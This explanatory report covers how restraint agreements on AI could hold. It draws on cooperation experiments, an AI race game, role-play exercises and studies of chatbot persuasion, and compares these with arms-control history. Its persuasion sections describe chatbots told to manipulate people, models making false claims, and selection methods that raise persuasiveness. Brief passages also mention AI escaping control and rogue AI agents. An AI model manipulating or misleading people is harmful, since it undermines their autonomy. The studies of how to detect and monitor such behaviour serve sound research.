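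The parties could weaken the incentive to win by promising to share what the winner gains. In Gan's game, a breakout is worth 3.2 because the winner takes all the strategic control. If the winner had to hand over 22 percent of that control, the breakout would be worth no more than keeping the agreement. Two companies could perhaps sign a profit-sharing contract and have a court enforce it, if competition law allowed it. But a government that had won a decisive advantage could refuse to share, and a rival that foresaw this would have little trust in the promise.

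## Laboratory experiments and simulations: whether people keep agreements under race pressure

Experimenters have tested whether people show restraint where game theory allows it. The participants, usually students, play for small sums in games like those that theorists analyse.

### The chance of another round

In the laboratory version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a random draw after each round decides whether the pair plays again. The chance of another round serves as the weight d in the condition for restraint. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared chances of zero, one half and three quarters, and also ran games whose length the players knew in advance. Players cooperated in roughly 9 percent of their choices when no further round could follow, 27 percent when the chance was one half and 38 percent when it was three quarters. Cooperation rose with the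 chance of another round, as the theory predicts, but even at three quarters players cheated in most of their choices.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette also varied the reward for cooperating. A player who cheated a cooperative partner got 50 points and the partner got 12. Each player got 25 if both cheated, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session, if both cooperated. With a reward of 32, players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25), or 72 percent. In sessions where the chance was too low to sustain cooperation, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience.

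Meeting the condition is not enough, though. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from many such experiments. People cooperated more where restraint could be an equilibrium, but high rates appeared only where cooperating was also a good bet for someone unsure of the other player. To see what that requires, suppose each player either always cheats or cooperates until the other cheats:

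| Reward if both cooperate | Lowest chance of another round at which restraint can hold | How sure a player must be of the other, if that chance is 75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 81% |
| 40 | 40% | 27% |
| 48 | 8% | 16% |

In the first row restraint is possible, but a player should cheat if they are only 70 percent sure that the other will show restraint, because the required confidence is 81 percent. The condition for restraint does not include the 12 points that a cheated player receives, but this payoff matters a great deal to a player with doubts. Raising it to 20 points would lower the required confidence in the first row to 63 percent. An agreement should therefore be easier to begin if it limits the damage from being cheated, for example by letting a developer restart its own programme quickly.

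### Paying to punish

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave 20 tokens to each member of a four-person group. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. Without punishment, contributions fell over ten rounds until most players gave little or nothing.

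Fehr and Gächter then let players see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce another player's earnings. People paid, though a selfish player never would, even when the groups changed every round and someone else would benefit from the offender's better behaviour. They punished more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose, and in groups that stayed together cooperation became almost complete.

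This affects whether threats to retaliate are believable. In Gan's model, a country retaliates only if it is better off doing so. Fehr and Gächter's players punished free riders even when they lost money by it, apparently because they were angry. Governments may be angry too, but bombing a data centre may start a war, whereas the students lost only a few coins by punishing. The players also knew exactly how much each person had contributed. Companies that suspect a rival of secret training, or campaigns that suspect manipulation, seldom know that much.

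### A danger point that nobody can locate

Some dangers arise only when a threshold is crossed. If everyone knows where the threshold is, the prisoner's dilemma can disappear. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of catastrophe then enforces an agreement, because a country that does slightly less than its share brings the catastrophe on itself.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with groups of ten whose contributions had to reach a threshold to avert a shared loss. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions. Neither was binding, and each player then decided separately how much to contribute. Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, while for others one or both were uncertain.

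Payoffs close to those in the experiment show why the two kinds of uncertainty have different effects. Each player can contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed pays each of the ten players €0.05, and if the group falls short of the threshold, each player loses €15.

Suppose the players know the threshold is 150 chips, and each has agreed to give 15. A player who holds back one chip saves €1 but causes a loss of €15, so nobody wants to hold back. It makes little difference if the loss is uncertain but averages €15, because the expected loss is still far more than the €1 saved.

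If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player saves €1 but loses €0.15 on average from the added risk, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. So the player holds back, although the ten players together lose €2, and the others do the same for the same reason. Once the total has fallen to 100, disaster is certain, and even the cheap chips are no longer worth buying.

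The players behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Barrett and Dannenberg found that collective action was "virtually assured" when the threshold was known, whether or not the size of the loss was certain, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In threshold experiments of this kind, proposals, pledges and contributions match closely when the threshold is known. When it is uncertain, people pledge less than they propose for the group and then contribute less than they pledged, so an ambitious joint target is poor evidence that the parties will meet it.

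Barrett and Dannenberg later asked how much uncertainty an agreement can survive. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they predicted a dividing line, with success on one side and failure on the other, and their laboratory results strongly supported it. With the payoffs above, the line falls where holding back a chip costs a player as much as it saves:

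15 / (width of the range) + 0.05 = 1

That gives a width of about 16 chips. Players can cooperate if they know that the threshold lies between 142 and 158, but halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 would not help. Barrett told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little unless the uncertainty is close to zero, and that climate science cannot reduce it that far.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape control or help kill millions of people, and informed guesses about the compute required vary by far more than a tenth either way. Developers also have no agreed probabilities to work with, unlike players in most of these experiments. Groups do particularly badly when they know neither the threshold nor the probabilities, though it helps if members signal early that they will contribute and share the burden fairly.

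The parties to an AI agreement can set a precise limit that everyone knows, such as the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a developer that slightly exceeds that ceiling probably won't cause a disaster, so the parties still have to penalize violations themselves. At a known danger point, the disaster itself would be the penalty.

AI also differs from the climate game because one developer may be able to cross the danger point alone. A generous player in the game can make up for a mean one, but a careful developer cannot offset a careless rival's model. This would matter less if the danger point were known and everyone believed in it, since no developer would want to cross it. While it is unknown, each new model adds a little risk for everyone, and its developer keeps most of the profit.

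### An AI race played for money

The experiment closest to an AI race is reported in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

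A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round, as many as 2.4 compared with 1 for mutual safety.

In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Two Safe players would therefore do clearly better than two Unsafe ones in the two riskier groups. But if one player chose Unsafe once while the other always chose Safe, the first would win outright with only a small risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

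From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The gap between the 10 percent group and the others is harder to interpret, because the researchers added that group after seeing the first results and it contained a much larger share of South Africans. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for such differences between the groups' participants.

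The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned. The title's claim about falling behind has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead went with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimate was that being further ahead went with more Unsafe choices.

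The players could not talk, make promises or inspect each other, so the experiment does not test an agreement. But it suggests that an agreement might break down if people copy a rival's last move. A single breach can then set off a series of breaches, and so can a false alarm that makes a careful rival look careless.

### Students, experts and role-play

Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what their players knew about the threshold, so they could be fairly confident that the uncertainty caused the collapse. Real treaties don't allow such a comparison, because governments have never signed the same treaty twice with only one clause changed. The comparisons between groups in these experiments are therefore more informative than the percentages. Students' choices were cooperative 38 percent of the time, but this is no basis for estimating how often China and the United States would keep a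 promise.

Governments can talk for months and care about their reputations, which should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. But their leaders change, they disagree about the payoffs, and one of them might win the race permanently. In EfD's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, an article from a network of environmental economists, Dannenberg says that real climate talks are more complex than the threshold game but have the same basic incentive problem. That seems right for the threshold result, which depends on a simple incentive. It is less convincing for punishment, because what a government would give up to retaliate is so different from what a laboratory player gives up.

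Role-play exercises have more realistic players but much less experimental control. The best-known on this subject is Intelligence Rising, a board game in which teams represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its designers say that shorter versions don't work. Its facilitators, drawing on 43 games played over four years, report that players repeatedly reached international agreements but then had trouble making them robust. These findings are the facilitators' impressions rather than a count of how many agreements held.

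In one small game, the player running China put large resources into secret moves from the first round and built a powerful advantage in cyber operations. Midway through the game, the American team was leading an effort to stop all development of advanced AI by international agreement. The game illustrates the breakout problem, but China's player had played before, and that experience may explain the secret moves as much as the incentives do.

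TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is some evidence of how experienced people behave under pressure, but the greater risk of invasion is only the moderator's judgement.

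Whether an agreement succeeds may depend heavily on which government wants it. A participant in two tabletop games from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, described opposite results. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an agreement to pause that succeeded. In the second, China had that role, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the difference to China having much less leverage than the United States. Two games are very weak evidence, and in both the scenario's designers, not the players, decided that one government would want to stop.

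RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a role-play about a crisis rather than a race, is relevant to punishment because participants had to judge who was responsible. They acted as senior American officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs of the exercise, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Fehr and Gächter's players did not have this difficulty, because they could see on screen who had held back contributions.

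## Persuasion experiments: whether manipulation can be measured and a breach detected

A panel deciding whether someone has broken a pact against manipulation would have only the messages and whatever it could learn about their effects. It could search the messages for manipulative techniques or measure how much they influenced people. Researchers have tried both with AI chatbots, and the two methods often give different results.

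### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues applied their definition of manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people recruited online, 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements, and gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards arguing for one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a side to argue for, without telling the participant. They also told it to use particular manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other half.

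Participants then gave their view again. Someone who had started on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale:

| Share of opponents who changed sides | After reading cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, talking to the model clearly moved more people than the cards did, but instructing the model to manipulate added so little that the difference could be chance. On supplements, the instruction made a real difference, and the model without it did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it duller to talk to. The supplement cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other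 users.

The researchers also gave people a chance to act on their views. About 40 percent signed a petition on the policy after talking to either version of the model, compared with 34 percent after reading the cards. Donations to a campaign group rose from 12 percent to 15 percent, which could be chance. About 61 percent staked bonus money on their investment choice, compared with 52 percent of those who read cards. The conversations made no detectable difference to what people did about the supplements. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

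The researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone, and casting doubt on that person's own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the model told to manipulate had a significantly larger effect than the other version in three of twelve comparisons.

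Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them. A model might also appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. But counting techniques was clearly a poor way to predict their effect.

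### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, then compared their views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques popular with campaigners, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's morals and drawing out the listener's own experiences, were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point.

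Training for persuasion increased the effect further. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies each time and send the one that scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

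But the most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of all the chatbots' claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the researchers told it to use facts. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

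*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, later revised) tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
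| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and 12 under the limits. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when they were being given false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

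The AI also beat the canvassers at raising money. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Neither group of researchers set out to measure manipulation. Most of what worked in their experiments was ordinary persuasion, using reasons and evidence about the question. The false claims are harder to classify, because under Google DeepMind's definition they would be manipulative if the model deliberately misrepresented the facts, which a count of errors cannot show. It is also unclear whether the speed of the messages was manipulative, because Hackenburg and colleagues think that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think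 of objections. Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They had consented to take part in research, but a political campaign that used AI to talk to voters without telling them would break a rule against undisclosed bots.

### A rule on techniques or a rule on effects

Suppose two campaigns agree to ban the eight manipulative techniques that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Inspectors checking transcripts would probably catch a chatbot that its owners had told to manipulate people. They would find far fewer violations by a chatbot that was given a goal but not told to manipulate, even though it changed nearly as many minds about policy. They would find none by a chatbot that persuaded people with 37 confident claims, a quarter of them false.

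The campaigns could instead agree that no chatbot may move people by more than, say, five points. This limit would cover techniques that nobody had thought to list, but inspectors would need a controlled trial to find a breach. The limit would also penalise good arguments. The debaters would have broken it, and so would an honest chatbot that gave people accurate facts they had not heard.

The parties would also have to decide which effect to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reported on AI models that tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Telling the models to use facts about the issue was among the most effective instructions for changing attitudes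 but the least effective for getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, though they compared at most 15 conditions at a time and could have missed a modest one. The models mainly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the cause, and mainly got signatures from people who already did. A test that measured only attitudes could therefore pass a chatbot that was very good at getting a campaign's supporters to act.

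A better test might compare two versions of the same chatbot, one that flatters and one that doesn't, while keeping the facts the same. Inspectors could then attribute any difference in results to the flattery. Good arguments would not count against the chatbot, because both versions would make them. The last two columns of Akbulut and colleagues' results are close to such a comparison, and suggest that manipulation added about 14 percentage points on supplements and perhaps nothing on policy. But the test would still need a trial for each suspected technique, and it would clear a campaign that tried to manipulate people and failed.

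The parties could also limit length and speed. The AI lost about 4 points when it was held to roughly 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inspectors could check both limits from a log without deciding whether anything was manipulative. These limits resemble a compute cap in being checkable but indirect. They would shorten truthful answers as well as misleading ones, and a campaign could make up the loss by holding more conversations.

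### Looking for a breach in a deployed system

The easiest check is to read the operator's instructions to the chatbot. An instruction to frighten voters is strong evidence of a breach. But a chatbot can manipulate people without such an instruction. Gemini used manipulative techniques in 8.8 percent of its replies when researchers told it only which side to take and not to deceive people. Inspectors should therefore also look at what the developer rewarded in training and at any software that chooses among the chatbot's drafts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive without retraining them. They used a second model to choose among each chatbot's drafts, so an inspector who examined only the chatbot's own training would have missed the method.

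Inspectors could also pose as voters and talk to the chatbot. They need no permission if the chatbot is open to the public, and they can repeat the same conversation with small changes. If they need thousands of conversations, they can have AI models play the voters, but the results may not match what real people experience. When Akbulut and colleagues tried this, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 22.3 percent of replies when given only a goal and 64.5 percent when told to manipulate, more than twice the rates with human participants. It also did so in 1.9 percent of replies when asked only to help the simulated person decide, so if a pact treated any single instance as a breach, nearly everyone would be accused of one. Testers may also miss a chatbot that pressures only people it has identified as lonely or frightened, unless they happen to play such a person convincingly.

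Samples of real conversations avoid the problem of acting, but they rarely catch rare abuses unless they are large. If a chatbot bullies one person in a thousand, inspectors must read about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing a case. A widespread practice is much easier to detect. Suppose inspectors take 100 replies from different policy conversations and raise an alarm if the automated judge flags 20 or more. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues found with real people, they would wrongly accuse a chatbot given a goal but not told to manipulate less than once in a thousand tests, and miss one told to manipulate about once in a hundred. But normal rates vary by subject. An honest campaign about flood defences will talk about danger more than one about parking, so inspectors would need a baseline for each subject.

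Only a randomised comparison can show what a deployed chatbot does to people. The operator would assign some users at random to a plainer version and compare what the two groups go on to do. The choice of comparison matters because a persuasive alternative makes the chatbot look harmless, as the supplement cards showed. A precise result would also take many conversations. The 2026 study compared about 1,000 conversations with debaters to a larger number with the AI, and its margin of error was 1.5 points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many conversations. Carroll and colleagues point out that the owners of deployed systems rarely permit such research, since the findings could damage their reputations. A pact would therefore need to make permission a condition of joining.

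### Private conversations

Rivals and journalists can see a television advertisement and complain about it, but not what a chatbot tells each voter in private, which will differ from one voter to the next. Personalisation had a small effect in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that tailoring adds little persuasive power, but tailoring still makes a breach harder to notice.

Inspectors who ask for the conversations will face privacy problems, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations from the debater study. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded it, does not allow researchers to share the rest with outsiders, partly because they often contain personal data. The other reason is that conversations labelled with how far each one changed someone's mind could be used to train more persuasive models,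 and an archive built to detect manipulation would carry the same risk.

The researchers released measurements taken from the conversations. Inspectors could similarly run their automated judge on the operator's computers and take away only the counts. Users could also volunteer their own conversations, although the people a chatbot has manipulated most successfully may be the least likely to complain. Neither method helps if a campaign runs a small model on its own machines and keeps no logs. The 2025 experiments showed that such a model could be about as persuasive as a leading commercial chatbot of 2024.

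### When raters disagree

All of these checks except the randomised comparison depend on a person or program recognising manipulation. On clear examples, Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge matched the experts 95 percent of the time. On difficult ones, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57 percent of the time, and those people rejected about three in ten of the cases it flagged. The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and slightly below zero between the experts and the ordinary people. The experts labelled only a few examples, all difficult, but a disputed case in a real pact would probably be difficult too.

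Other researchers got better results, though not good ones. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 35 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.61, which means their scores were often close. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, compared an AI judge with human raters on 1,680 dialogues. The correlation was 0.46, even after adjusting for some raters being much harsher than others. The researchers call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous because it leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

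Raters agree more often when they answer a narrower question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), each rater judged whether a chatbot's reply fitted one written description of a violation. Pairs of people agreed 89 percent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with people 87 percent of the time. Factual accuracy also seems easier to judge than manipulation. In the 2025 experiments, the automated fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. So a pact might do better to require, for example, that 90 percent of a chatbot's checkable claims be accurate. False alarms make a vaguely worded pact collapse, and this rule would produce fewer of them than a ban on manipulation, though it would not stop a campaign from choosing true facts misleadingly.

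### Long relationships and whole electorates

The conversations in these experiments were short, and most of their effect faded. In the debater study, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and were between strangers, with paid, consenting participants. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

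People who talk to the same chatbot every day for a year may come to trust it, and it has many chances to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues note that a system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but one trained to pursue a goal over many steps could learn to do it gradually. These experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, multiply it or make people tired of being persuaded. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They cannot, for example, talk a participant out of his real savings, so the cases that a pact would most need to prevent have the least experimental evidence.

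Results for individuals do not translate directly into election results. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. That shift was among people who had the conversation, and most voters would never start one. If one voter in twenty did, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, average opinion in the electorate would move by about a tenth of a point, and less if the other side had a chatbot too. However, a false claim can spread well beyond the voter who first heard it, and experiments that compare individuals cannot measure that spread.

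## Historical record: agreements on weapons, ozone and risky research

Governments and scientists have promised restraint when far more was at stake than in laboratory games. Five well-known agreements differ in what they banned and in how others could check compliance.

| Agreement | Forbidden act | Monitoring | Penalty | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Building large warships beyond set limits | Parties exchanged data on new ships; no inspection | None in the text | In force from 1923; ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
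| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No inspection | Complaint to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | In force since 1975, with no end date |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and on-site inspection until 2001 | None beyond the right to withdraw | No end date, but the United States left in 2019 |
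| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making or using ozone-depleting chemicals beyond a falling limit | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade bans against non-members; members can lose privileges | In force since 1989, with no end date |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | Scientists' knowledge of each other's work | Colleagues' disapproval; from 1976, loss of federal grants | Pause from July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules |

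### Warships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns with a bore wider than eight inches. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain to eventually have 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. The Americans gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, the British 23 and the Japanese 17.

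The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies were soon building cruisers of exactly that size. In 1930 the powers met again in London to limit cruisers too, and extended the pause on battleships through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

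Several parties also cheated on size. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, report that two American aircraft carriers weighed closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. The American navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons of protection when a party refitted an existing ship. Japan's cruiser Atago and Italy's Gorizia were each about 20 percent heavier than announced. British officers discovered the Gorizia's real weight only in 1936, when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs. Foreign navies could not easily check a ship's weight from outside, although they could count ships.

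Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty required two years' warning, so the other navies had time to plan for its end.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. That wording allows vaccine research, but the same laboratory and bacteria can also be used to make weapons. The convention provides no inspectors, and even if it did, they would have to work out what the scientists intended.

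The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued for two decades.

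No state used the complaint procedure against the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed an investigation. Russia was the first to use it, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine. The Security Council declined to investigate.

### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a clearer boundary, since range is a physical property of a missile. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified, because the banned missiles were gone.

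In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new missile in the forbidden range. American intelligence officials later said Russia had disguised the tests so that each looked legal by itself. Engineers first fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

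### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the original Montreal Protocol, industrial countries had to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1999. As substitutes improved, the parties tightened the rules, requiring industrial countries to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

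Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them either, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. A fund paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined. Every UN member state has now ratified the protocol.

Measurements of the atmosphere can be used to check national reports. In 2018, researchers who measure trace gases announced that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, scientists traced at least about half of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Scientists discovered the breach without inspecting factories, but it took about six years.

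### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or drug resistance, and those that might insert genes from animal viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated danger and still barred the riskiest experiments. No breach of the pause is known. The pause lasted seven months, involved a small community whose members mostly knew each other, and did not affect most of biology.

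In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Within a year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them. The team was competing with one at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, and used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified. It destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public learned of the breach months later from a journalist. The institutes began loosening the rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

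### Why a state that is not cheating may refuse inspection

Only the INF Treaty put foreign inspectors on the ground. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so seldom accept them. Fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain an arms race, because a state could dispel a rival's fear by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the permitted ones.

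In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other watches. Let p be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and m the chance that the other side detects the work if it does not. S is the reward for complying, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught, k is the cost of the work, and d is the weight on the next period. The first state complies if

d × [p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

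The bracket is the chance that the other side finds out, either by catching the work or because the weapon appears. With illustrative values of d = 0.9, S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.05, detection has to work at least 38 percent of the time if p is 10 percent, and at least 93 percent of the time if p is 20 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The inspected state can raise m by letting the inspectors see more. But every extra site they visit also improves the other side's prospects in a war, and beyond some point the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. If that point comes before m is high enough, no deal is possible. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

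Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, yet his officials kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. They did so mostly at his palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

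Coe and Vaynman also use the theory to explain why the powers limited battleships in 1922 but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and journalists could see it. Airliners could be converted into bombers, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors in factories and depots. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how few supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

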